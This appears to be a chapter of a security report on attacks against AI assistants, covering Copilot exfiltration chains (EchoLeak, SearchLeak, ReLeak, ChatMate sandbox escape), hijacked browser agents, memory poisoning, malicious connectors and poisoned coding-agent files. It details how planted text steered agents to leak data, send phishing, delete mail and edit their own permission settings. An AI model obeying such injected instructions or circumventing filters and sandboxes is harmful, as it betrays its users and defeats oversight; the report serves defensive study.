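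Ravia suggests that defences should look for cases where text from outside leads the assistant to access internal data. This is more promising than looking for suspicious wording, which an attacker can change freely. However, legitimate emails often require the same access. To tell a customer when an order will arrive, the assistant has to check the company's records, so a strict ban would also stop many ordinary replies.

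Getting the data out required two more steps. Copilot removed outside links and pictures from its answers, but it missed those written in a less common Markdown form that puts the address on a separate line. The browser would still have refused to load a picture from the attacker's server, which was not on the list of permitted sites. Several Microsoft services were on the list, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found a SharePoint service that did so only if the victim had accepted an invitation, and then a Teams service that needed no invitation. The victim's browser requested a picture from Teams, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the private data in the address.

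Copilot normally shows which documents it has used, which might have revealed the attack. The researchers therefore added an instruction never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons.

Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published, about five months after the report. Ravia writes that a company's administrators could not have prevented the attack by changing any setting, and that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. He also calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application built on a language model. That claim deserves some caution, because Aim was selling protection against such attacks. On the day of publication, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Its main advance was that the attacker only had to send an email, and the user did not have to direct the assistant to a malicious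 page or file.

### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis found another way to take data from the company version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that chained three flaws and, like Reprompt, began with a link. The link led to Copilot's real search page and contained a search query written by the attacker. The attack required the victim to click the link, after which Copilot immediately carried out the query as instructions.

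EchoLeak used an email, whose text developers can label as retrieved content, but the query in a SearchLeak link reached Copilot where the user's own request would normally go. A defence that distrusts only retrieved content would therefore not have applied to it.

Copilot then found an email and wrote an answer containing a picture whose address included the email's subject line. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned the code for displaying pictures into harmless plain text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser had already requested the picture by the time the safeguard ran.

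The browser would have blocked a picture from the attacker's site, but it allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing lets people search with a picture, and its servers will fetch that picture from any address a user supplies. The attacker used this feature to have Bing request an address containing the stolen subject line, so Bing relayed the data as Teams had in EchoLeak.

Many services put login codes in email subject lines. An attacker who already knows a victim's password for another site could try to sign in, wait for the site to email a code, and read the code through Copilot once the victim clicked the link. Taler writes that an attacker could also use the flaw to get meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans, because Copilot can open everything the user can.

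Microsoft rated the flaw critical and, as Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft 365* reports, fixed it in early June 2026. Varonis published its account the following week. Taler advises users to inspect links before they click, but this offers little protection here because the link leads to a genuine Microsoft site. More usefully, he recommends that developers make the answer safe when the browser displays it, and that they treat any permitted site that fetches addresses for other people as a possible route for leaking data.

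### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email, Copilot retrieved it during a normal request, and Microsoft's filter failed to stop it. Cato AI Labs, formed from Aim Security's researchers after Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, published the attacks on 3 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts.

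The wording of the email again affected whether Copilot obeyed. Copilot refused a direct command but followed one framed as a business requirement, according to Cato's findings as quoted in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The refusal suggests that Microsoft's defences had some effect against obvious attacks. But Microsoft can't simply have Copilot refuse business requirements too, because handling them is an office assistant's job. Cato's researchers used AI agents to help them search for wording that worked, so their success doesn't show how often an attacker's first attempt would succeed.

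The three attacks differed in how the data left:

- **Pictures fetched by Bing.** Copilot put confidential information into the address of a picture in its answer, and Bing requested that address from the attacker's server.
- **Generated documents.** Copilot created a file with a link that contained the data. Microsoft's systems process new files in the background, and in doing so they opened the link. The researchers managed this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
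- **The code interpreter.** Copilot ran a short program that sent the data directly to the attacker's server. Copilot runs such programs in a sandbox, and Microsoft's documentation stated that this sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out. The researchers found ways round the block.

The attack through generated documents is the hardest of the three for a user to notice, because the data can leave after the chat has ended. The browser's list of permitted sites doesn't stop it, because Microsoft's own servers open the link. The attack through the code interpreter doesn't need a picture or a link. Each attack worked on its own. An attacker could in theory have used one when another failed, but the researchers did not demonstrate all three together.

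Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the code interpreter on 17 September, the one in generated documents on 11 November and the one in pictures on 15 November. The first fix took four to seven weeks, and the other two took roughly 12 to 16 weeks each. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on the flaws, only the one in the code interpreter had a full entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

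None of these disclosures reports a theft from a real customer. Cato said it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, and Microsoft had said the same of EchoLeak. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the victim of such an attack has little to notice. The victim never opens the email, Copilot can leave it out of its list of sources, and the final request to the attacker may come from Microsoft's servers. Microsoft is best placed to look for traces, and outsiders have to rely on what it reports. Prompt injection has been used in real attacks, but no public account links those attacks to these flaws.

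### What each fix left open

| Attack | What carried the data | What Microsoft had blocked | What remained open | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Address of a picture | Outside links in the usual format, and pictures from unapproved sites | A less common link format, and a Teams service that fetched outside addresses | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Address of a picture | Picture code in finished answers, and pictures from unapproved sites | The moments before the answer was complete, and Bing's picture search | Early June 2026 |
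| ReLeak, pictures | Address of a picture | Pictures from unapproved sites | Requests made by Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, documents | Link inside a new file | Requests from the chat page to unapproved sites | Background processing of files | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Program run by Copilot | Outgoing traffic from the sandbox | Gaps in that block | 17 September 2026 |

In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the ReLeak attack that used pictures, the browser followed its rules and contacted only approved sites. The rules failed because an approved site could be made to contact an unapproved one. A single service that allows this is enough to defeat a list of permitted sites, and a company as large as Microsoft runs many services. Two of these attacks used Bing. Cato reported the flaws it found at least seven weeks after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so that fix evidently did not close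 every route through Bing.

Cato concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. The criticism has some merit, because the same team got past the same kind of filter with the same kind of email more than a year later. The number of flaws is weaker evidence. Researchers with AI agents can test far more prompts than in 2025, so they might find more flaws even in an improved product. Copilot can also now create documents and run code, which adds ways for data to leak.

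The problem extends beyond Microsoft. Security researchers have focused on Copilot because so many companies use it, and an assistant with no published flaws may just have been studied less. An agent that runs programs more freely also exposes its user to risks beyond data theft, as researchers showed by attacking the agent Manus with a single email. Stricter rules on where an assistant may send data would have stopped several of these attacks, if the rules covered every service acting on the assistant's behalf and not just the user's browser.

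### Leaks without an attacker

An assistant can also reveal private information when nobody is trying to steal it. People Matters describes a fictional video sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns from a confidential restructuring document that she may lose her job in February. Real companies have the same weakness. Microsoft says Copilot opens only what the user already has permission to see, but in many companies, old sharing settings, public links and groups with too many members give employees access to far more than anyone intended.

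Before assistants, over-sharing of this kind often did little damage, because an employee might have had access to the restructuring plan for years without knowing it existed. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, argues that companies built their permission systems for people and relied on inconvenience to discourage the curious, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". An employee could also have found the file with an ordinary search engine, but only by looking for it. An assistant may bring it up in answer to an unrelated question.

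Bargury says his company, Zenity, has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. He gives no numbers, and Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so his statement shows that such leaks happen but not how common they are.

Companies can label emails and documents as confidential and set a policy that keeps labelled material away from Copilot. In at least one case, a fault let Copilot summarise confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. Microsoft acknowledged the fault and said it had fixed it. Users can normally read their own sent mail and drafts anyway, so the fault would not by itself have shown the emails to anyone new. But it put them into the model's context, where an attacker could have extracted them with a planted instruction of the kind used in EchoLeak.

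Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole. He recommends that companies assume agents will find the data, and focus on detecting this and reacting quickly. Monitoring is useful in a company with millions of files, where no one can check every sharing setting. But it wouldn't help the employee in the sketch, who would already have read about her redundancy by the time an alarm went off. Correcting the permissions on the most sensitive files would have prevented that leak. It would also leave less for an outsider to steal, since an attacker who takes control of an assistant can reach whatever its user can.

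## Acting on web accounts with the user's authority

An assistant with a user's logins can send messages, spend money and change passwords, and websites will treat all of these as the user's actions. An attacker who steers the assistant can therefore do these things too, as well as steal private mail. Programmers knew about the underlying weakness long before chatbots existed.

### The confused deputy

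The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records.

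The customer had no right to change that file, and the compiler did what its programmers had designed it to do. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to tell the operating system which one it was using for a particular request. An assistant is in a similar position:

| At Tymshare | With an assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant |
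| Permission to write in the system directory | The user's access tokens and logged-in sessions |
| The file name that the customer supplied | An instruction planted in an email or web page |
| The operating system, which checked only the compiler's permission | The website, which checks only the token or session |
| The billing records | The user's messages, money and settings |

The comparison with Tymshare's compiler isn't exact. The compiler received the file name in a place reserved for it, so a programmer could at least tell which input came from the customer. An assistant receives everything in one sequence of text. The Tymshare customer also gave the compiler its task, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user gives the task and a stranger misuses the user's authority.

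Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but customers sometimes had good reason to write in other directories, and a list of forbidden files would need constant additions. Tymshare then added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using. Some programs needed more than two authorities, and the rules became harder to follow.

His preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies one file and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing records without already having one. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents. In the invoice example, the assistant might receive a capability for one message and another to create one calendar event. This works when someone can say in advance what the task requires. To "sort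 out my inbox", however, the assistant would need a capability for the whole inbox, which an attacker could then exploit through a planted email.

### Why a website can't tell who clicked

Web security has mostly assumed that a person is operating the browser, as Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* points out. A browser agent's requests carry the same session cookie as the user's own, so the website treats both alike.

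In an early demonstration, the security company WithSecure explained how an agent clicks, using an open-source browser extension called Taxy AI. The extension reduced each page to its buttons and text fields and numbered them. The model wrote the number of the button to click, and the extension clicked it through Chrome's debugger interface, which programmers normally use to test pages. Clicks sent this way can pass through the browser's ordinary input system, so the page cannot easily distinguish them from a person's.

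Browsers give web pages a property for every click called `isTrusted`, which is false if a script on the page simulated the click. If an agent uses the browser's own input, the property is true, as it is for a person, so a page can't use it to distinguish them.

A website could look for signs of automation, such as unusual speed, but it might block some genuine customers. It could also ask for a new code before a sensitive change, but if the code is emailed, an agent with access to the user's mailbox can fetch it. Even if every agent identified itself, the website couldn't tell whether the user wanted the action.

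### Reading one site and acting on another

The same-origin policy in browsers prevents a script from one site from reading pages on another, so a forum page open in one tab can't read the bank account open in the next. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker tries to act on the bank's site without reading it. A malicious page makes the browser send a request to the bank, and the browser may attach the bank's cookie. Banks commonly defend against this by putting a secret value in their forms and refusing requests that lack it. The malicious page can't read the form, so it can't supply the value.

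A browser agent can get around both protections. It reads the attacker's instruction as text on the forum page, then opens the bank's real page and fills in the real form, including the secret value. The browser has nothing to block, because the instruction travelled through the model's context and no script crossed from one site to the other.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated such attacks on products including Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes one test in which a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A planted comment under the post redirected Atlas to the attacker's page. Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the user's browser, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact.

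In another test, Atlas put goods in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had barred Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus, which wasn't covered by that restriction, acted as a second confused deputy.

In Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, a user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which contained invisible instructions. The researchers used the attack to copy the inbox and share the user's Google Drive files with an outside account. They also took over Slack and X accounts by requesting a sign-in or password reset and having Claude find the emailed code.

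Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged a report in January. According to SecurityWeek, the attacks on Atlas have no easy patch because the product is meant to read pages and act on other sites. A developer could limit which sites an agent may open during a task, but this would make the agent somewhat less useful. Zenity's demonstrations show that these attacks can work, but not how often they succeed.

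### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

An attacker can also misuse a browser agent through its ordinary software, without planting any text. In July 2026, Manifold Security described how another browser extension could start tasks in Anthropic's extension, Claude for Chrome.

Anthropic had already dealt with two related flaws. The first let a malicious web page send Claude instructions through a hidden component on the page. Anthropic fixed it by accepting messages only from the exact address claude.ai, according to an earlier report in The Hacker News (2026). In April, LayerX researchers showed with an attack they called ClaudeBleed that this check was too weak, because other extensions can run scripts on claude.ai. In May, Anthropic restricted outside requests to nine fixed tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

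The forged click got around the remaining protection. The Hacker News (2026) describes the following sequence:

1. The user has Claude for Chrome, with browser control switched on, and another extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. Browser control is on by default after setup.
2. The other extension adds a button to the claude.ai page, labelled with one of the nine tasks, and simulates a click on it.
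3. Claude's extension checks that the task is on its list, but doesn't check `isTrusted` to see whether the click was real.
4. Claude's side panel opens with the prompt for that task, such as the one for Gmail.
5. In the default mode of the time, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", Claude started immediately.

Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other mode. The choice of model made no difference because the flaw was in the extension.

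The attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious or compromised extension. That extension can choose only from the nine tasks, and Manifold showed that a forged click triggers one. An attacker who wanted the mail itself would still need a way to collect what Claude read. The flaw could be more useful combined with prompt injection, because an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, then use the forged click to have Claude read the inbox without waiting for the user to ask.

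Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News inspected the version released on 7 July, eight releases later, and found that the check was still missing. There was no patch as of 14 July, although Manifold says one line of code would reject simulated clicks.

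Manifold also found that the side panel would start without permission checks if its address contained a certain setting. Only Claude's own extension could create such an address, so Anthropic treated this as a feature for tasks the user had already allowed to run unattended. Manifold is concerned that a future bug might let an outsider add the setting, which would remove the approval step from the forged-click attack.

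Anthropic still called the extension a beta in July but has since made it generally available. By default, Claude now approves actions it considers safe. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that a classifier compares each action with the user's original request. This should help against planted text that changes the task. It may help less against a forged click, because the forged task would replace the user's request and Claude's actions would match it. The announcement doesn't mention the forged-click flaw.

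### Instructions stored in memory

An attacker who gets an instruction into an assistant's memory can influence the assistant long after the user has closed the email that contained the instruction. This is called memory poisoning, and the CoSnitch attack on Copilot was one example.

WithSecure's test with Taxy AI used a short-lived version of the same idea. Taxy's only memory was a running list of its thoughts and actions, so the planted email included an instruction to repeat the new task in every thought. This kept the task in the context after Taxy had left the email. The instruction disappeared when the task ended, whereas one stored in permanent memory can affect conversations months later.

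The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a newer experiment, in which researchers connected an agent to a test inbox and sent emails to that inbox from an account they controlled. The emails passed the normal spam filters. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user. That figure measures only the first stage of an attack, because the saved instructions do harm only if they enter a later conversation and affect what the agent does.

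Suppose an attacker's email leads an assistant to save a false address for the user's accountant. Months later, the user asks the assistant to send their tax documents to the accountant. The request is genuine, but the documents go to the attacker. The original email is no longer in the model's context, so unless the application recorded where the address came from, the model can't detect that a stranger supplied it.

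Deleting an email doesn't delete a note the assistant has saved from it. A developer could prevent the assistant from saving anything it reads in an email, but people want it to remember details such as a contact's new phone number. Asking the user to confirm each new note is a compromise, though a false address for an accountant may not look suspicious.

### Stolen access tokens

A thief who has an access token can use the account directly, without tricking the assistant. In August 2025, thieves did this to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. These businesses had connected Drift to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where they kept their customer records.

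The thieves first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store code, and had access from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the access tokens for its customers' connections, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports. When Salesloft published these findings in September, investigators still didn't know how the thieves had entered the GitHub account.

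From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Companies' support records can contain such secrets, so one stolen token could lead to further break-ins. The thieves also read email in what Google called a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

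Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's active tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Eight days later, Google warned customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the breach. By September, only 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). Google's count includes organisations that may have lost nothing, and the count of confirmed cases leaves out any that hadn't checked or hadn't publicly disclosed that they were affected.

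The breach had little to do with AI, because any company that stores its customers' tokens can lose them. It matters for assistants because their makers may hold tokens for a great many mailboxes and other accounts. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would offer no protection against this kind of theft. Users can reduce the risk by disconnecting services they no longer use, since a thief can't use a token after the service has cancelled it.

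### Dishonest and altered connectors

Users also have to trust whoever writes their connectors. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, a connector for sending email, was secretly sending copies of messages to its author. The package used the name of Postmark, an email service. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published a connector of its own on npm, the public software library where the package appeared.

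Koi found nothing wrong with the package up to version 1.0.15. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. That version had one new line of code, which added a BCC recipient to every outgoing email. The copies could include invoices, internal messages and password reset links.

The theft happened in the connector, which added the extra address after the model had written a normal tool call with the recipient the user wanted. If an application had asked the user to approve that tool call, the user would have seen only the intended recipient. Checking the model's output for signs of prompt injection would also have found nothing.

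ThaiCERT reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. The download figure isn't a count of victims, because one person can download a package several times, and some people who downloaded it may never have used the altered version. Koi estimated from weekly downloads that the package may have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* cautions that the true scale is unknown and may have been smaller. Removing the package from npm did not remove it from computers where people had installed it.

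Koi blamed the lack of security around MCP. That is partly justified, because a connector often receives broad access and an assistant may call it hundreds of times a day, but the same line of code would have worked in an ordinary email program. A risk more specific to assistants is that a dishonest author can use a tool's description to give the model instructions about other tools. For example, a weather tool's description could include an instruction to add the user's calendar entries to every weather request. The model can read that instruction without the user asking about the weather in a particular way or receiving a malicious email.

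A legitimate connector can change after the user approves it. PromptArmor, another security company, tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, and The Next Web reports that 931 of them changed within six weeks. Their makers added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which can. A user's original approval can therefore quickly become out of date, though software updates are routine and these figures aren't evidence of malice. An application can keep the approved version until the user accepts a new one, but this delays security fixes.

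### Which actions can be undone

The harm from a hijacked assistant, stolen token or dishonest connector depends partly on whether the user can undo the consequences, which is often harder than restoring the account.

| Action | What the user can reverse | What may be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Passwords and keys, by replacing them | Loss of privacy, if the data has reached someone else |
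| Drafting | The whole draft, by deleting it | Nothing, unless someone sends it |
| Sending | Very little after delivery | The recipient's knowledge, and any harm to people who trusted the message |
| Buying | Often the payment, through a cancellation or refund | Money sent by irreversible means, and goods that can't be recovered |
| Changing security settings | The settings, if the user can still sign in | Loss of the account, and whatever the attacker did while in control |

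Read access can do lasting harm even though it changes nothing in the account. If an attacker extracts a medical letter, the user can't reverse the disclosure, whereas they could replace a stolen password. Drafting is safer than sending because the user can check the message first. This protection is weaker if the access token also allows sending, as Gmail's permission for drafts does.

In tests in 2025, before it added new defences, Anthropic found that an email about "mailbox hygiene", supposedly from the user's employer, could get Claude to delete the user's emails without asking for confirmation. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages for 30 days, so a user who noticed in that time could recover them, unless the attacker had also emptied the bin.

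Once an agent has sent a message or bought something, the user may need other people or companies to help undo it. Gmail lets users cancel a message for at most 30 seconds after pressing "Send", which is little help if an agent sends it overnight. A shop may cancel an order before dispatch, and a bank may refund a fraudulent card payment, but the user may struggle to persuade either that a purchase from their own browser was unauthorised. When Anthropic first tested its Chrome extension with users in 2025, it had Claude ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data, as Willison noted in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*.

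Changes to security settings can be the most serious because they can stop the user from reversing everything else. An attacker who replaces the password and recovery address can lock the user out while sending messages or placing orders. A less noticeable change, such as a rule that forwards all incoming mail, can keep leaking data after the user disconnects the assistant.

An account takeover can begin with a login code taken from the user's mailbox. Users can make this harder by getting their codes from an app or using a physical security key, although many sites will still reset a password by email.

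## Writing and running code

Language models are unreliable at mechanical computation. A model that tries to add up 4,000 expense claims may write a plausible but wrong total, whereas a ten-line program will add them correctly. Chatbot makers therefore let the model write a program, run it and read the result. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot does this when a user asks it to analyse a spreadsheet, draw a chart or process a document. Coding agents run programs for most of their work.

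### One permission for any action

The email agents described earlier could only retrieve, search, draft and send messages, so a developer could list everything they might do and put a check on each action. A tool that runs code accepts any program the model can write. With it, an assistant can copy a folder, compress it and send it to another computer without a separate tool for each step. The developer can't tell from the list of tools what the assistant can do, because that depends on what the machine allows.

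Checks are also harder to write for code. An application can check a call to `send_email` by comparing the recipient with the user's contacts. To check a program, it would have to work out what the program will do, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. A checker can reject any program it can't analyze, but it would then reject many harmless programs.

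A person approving a program may see even less of it than a checker would. The security company Straiker described an attack in which Google's coding agent Antigravity uploaded certificates and keys to an attacker's server. The approval prompt showed a script's name and location but not its contents. The user could find out where the files had gone only from the agent's summary afterwards.

An agent that can write files may also be able to extend its own permissions. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of attacks on AI products, many of them coding agents. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* summarises one in which an injected instruction led the coding agent Amp to edit a settings file that held its own limits. The edit could allow new commands and new MCP servers. Amp's makers have fixed this.

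Code execution can also expose old flaws to attackers. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* notes that known bugs can go unexploited in a company's internal systems for years. An agent that reads outside text and acts on those systems lets strangers reach the bugs indirectly. In Trend Micro's demonstration, the attack encrypted every email address in a customer database with the attacker's key.

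### What the code can reach

The possible damage depends on where the code runs.

| | Code interpreter in a chatbot | Coding agent on a programmer's machine | Agent in a build system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Files the user uploads and files the code creates | Everything the programmer's account can open, unless a sandbox blocks it | The project's source code and the packages it releases |
| Credentials | Usually none in the sandbox, though the assistant may have connectors outside it | Keys for servers, cloud accounts and code repositories, often in ordinary files | Often keys for publishing releases and for paid services, including the AI model |
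| Network | Blocked by design in Copilot, open in Manus | Usually open | Usually open, because builds download packages |
| Other people's software | Little, unless the code escapes to a shared server | Any project the programmer can change | Every copy of the next release |

A build system tests a project and packages it for release when someone changes the code. Some teams have added agents to their build systems to sort bug reports or review proposed changes. Darktrace's *When Trust Becomes the Attack Surface* (2026) calls the temporary machines that do this work "high-trust, low-visibility" zones. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project, so a stranger's text may reach an agent that works close to the publishing keys while nobody is watching.

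### An email that became a program

In October 2026 Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, reported an attack on Manus through its Gmail connection. The researchers sent an email with a hidden instruction in plain form, which Manus identified as malicious and reported to the user. But according to TechRadar, they concluded that Manus had already been trying to follow the instruction when a safeguard interrupted it. Because the safeguard worked only if it detected the danger, they looked for a form of the instruction that it wouldn't detect.

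They tried several encodings, which turn text into characters that look meaningless until someone decodes them. The one that worked was an obscure way of writing the programming language JavaScript with only a few different characters. The attack then went as follows:

1. Manus read the email through its Gmail connector.
2. It treated the strange characters as content to decode and display.
3. It decoded them by running them as a program on the server where it did its work.
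4. The program ran and returned its output.
5. Manus warned the user about the email.

The safeguard depended on what the email meant, which Manus could not determine without decoding it. The decoding tool also ran programs, so trying to read the email set off the attack. A decoder that could only turn characters into text would have prevented this.

Salt's program was a harmless test statement, but it showed that a stranger could run code inside Manus by sending an email. An attacker could have sent a harmful program instead. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a rating of the product by the security company Adversa AI, describes an agent with full administrative control of its machine, unrestricted network access and connectors to services such as GitHub and the payment company Stripe. Code with that access could send out the files Manus was working on, and it could return false results that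 lead the model to misuse its connectors. Salt reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

Rehberger had taken over Manus's machine by another route the year before. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how an injected instruction led Manus to open a web page that collected the address and password of its programming environment. Rehberger then logged in with them and had full control. He reported this on 1 June 2025. His attack used readable instructions, whereas Salt had to disguise the instructions, which suggests that the safeguards had improved in between.

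Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to extract a secret from it. Willison (2026) reports that some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing credentials or running code from emails. The result is encouraging evidence that an email agent can withstand many attempts, but it covers only one model guarding one secret. It is weaker evidence about attacks like Salt's, because an agent that treats the task as decoding a message may not apply its rule against running code.

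### ChatMate

Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data security company Rubrik, found a way to use a Word document to control someone else's Copilot remotely. The attack, which he called ChatMate, got past several layers of protection.

The victim received a document that looked like routine business and uploaded it to Copilot, asking it to fill in some details. The document also contained hidden instructions. Copilot's safety layer normally blocked code that examined the environment it ran in, so Lahav hid the code in compressed data and presented the task as a harmless speed test. Copilot unpacked the data and ran the code. In rare cases, it unpacked the code but declined to run it.

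The code now ran in a sandbox with no internet access and few privileges. Lahav found that ordinary programs could edit a startup script that had full administrative rights. He added to the script and gained those rights himself. He gained little from this at first, because the sandbox was disposable and still cut off from the network. He also could not reach other users' sessions.

Lahav escaped the sandbox through a helper service belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The service ran on the host, the larger machine that contained the sandbox, but programs in the sandbox could send it requests without a password. A flaw in how it handled file names let Lahav write files on the host, and with further work he could run programs there as an administrator. Microsoft had blocked internet access for the sandbox but not for the host, so he could now contact his own server.

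Lahav first used this connection to copy documents that the user had uploaded. He found that disappointing, because most of a victim's mail, files and chats never enter the sandbox. Then he realised that he could also send text in. The hidden instructions in the document made Copilot treat the program's output as new instructions and return the results to the program. The attacker could type a request, have Copilot carry it out with the victim's permissions, read the answer and type the next request, until Copilot reached its maximum number of turns.

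This shows a limit to the common rule of keeping credentials out of the sandbox. Anthropic argues that nobody can extract credentials from a sandbox if they never enter it. Copilot's connections to the mailbox stayed outside the sandbox, but Lahav didn't need to steal them because he could direct the assistant that held them. Copilot was again a confused deputy, and this time the attacker could adapt each request to its last answer.

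HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the attacker asked for every document containing passwords. The victim's screen showed only a harmless reply about the uploaded document. Microsoft had already fixed the Copilot flaws when Lahav recorded the demonstration, so he simulated the internet connection to the attacker. He says the rest was real.

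| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Lahav reports the sandbox and host flaws to Microsoft |
| 19 March | Microsoft fixes the flaw that gave administrative rights in the sandbox |
| Mid-April | Microsoft fixes the escape to the host |
| 9 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory for the escape, as CVE-2026-32193 |
| 30 July and 6 August | Rubrik publishes its accounts |

Microsoft paid Lahav $48,000. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, lists no known exploitation and rates exploitation as unlikely. Copilot users didn't have to install anything, but the faulty service also ran on machines that other companies rent through Azure Kubernetes Service, and those companies had to update them.

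Lahav had to combine five flaws in Microsoft's cloud software to develop the attack, and he got stuck and put the project aside for about a month. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), Rubrik's summary for business readers, calls the attack "relatively easy to do", which is fair only for someone who already has the finished document.

All five were conventional programming mistakes, such as a missing password check. Lahav told reporters that the sandbox had exposed more to attack than it needed to. Microsoft could fix the mistakes completely, but the fixes did not make Copilot better at ignoring hidden text in a document. The ReLeak researchers later found other gaps in the block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's code interpreter.

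### Hostile text in a programmer's work

A coding agent reads a lot of material written by strangers. This includes bug reports on a project's public page, as well as the code and documentation of the project's dependencies, which are packages by other people that may have dependencies of their own. Programmers expect all of this to contain commands, so a planted command doesn't stand out as it would in a personal email.

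Tenet Security showed that one fake bug report could hijack coding assistants and make them run an attacker's code on a programmer's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* adds that an attacker could leave back doors in the assistant's configuration, memory and tools, so closing the bug report would not end the intrusion. Security software has little to flag because the assistant uses access that the company has already granted.

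Documentation written for agents can also carry an attack. Many projects now have a file called AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for coding agents. Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment in which this file directed agents to a picture with instructions inside it. Two automated code reviewers, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, missed the problem. CodeRabbit skips such pictures by default, and Bugbot reported nothing even though the picture contained the words "malicious prompt injection".

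The instructions had no effect until a programmer asked for a routine feature. In one complete run, the coding agent Cursor wrote the feature and added a list of 311 numbers near the top of the code. The numbers encoded the project's secret keys, and an attacker could decode them once the code was public. The attack requires someone to accept the altered file first, and a single run does not show how often it would work.

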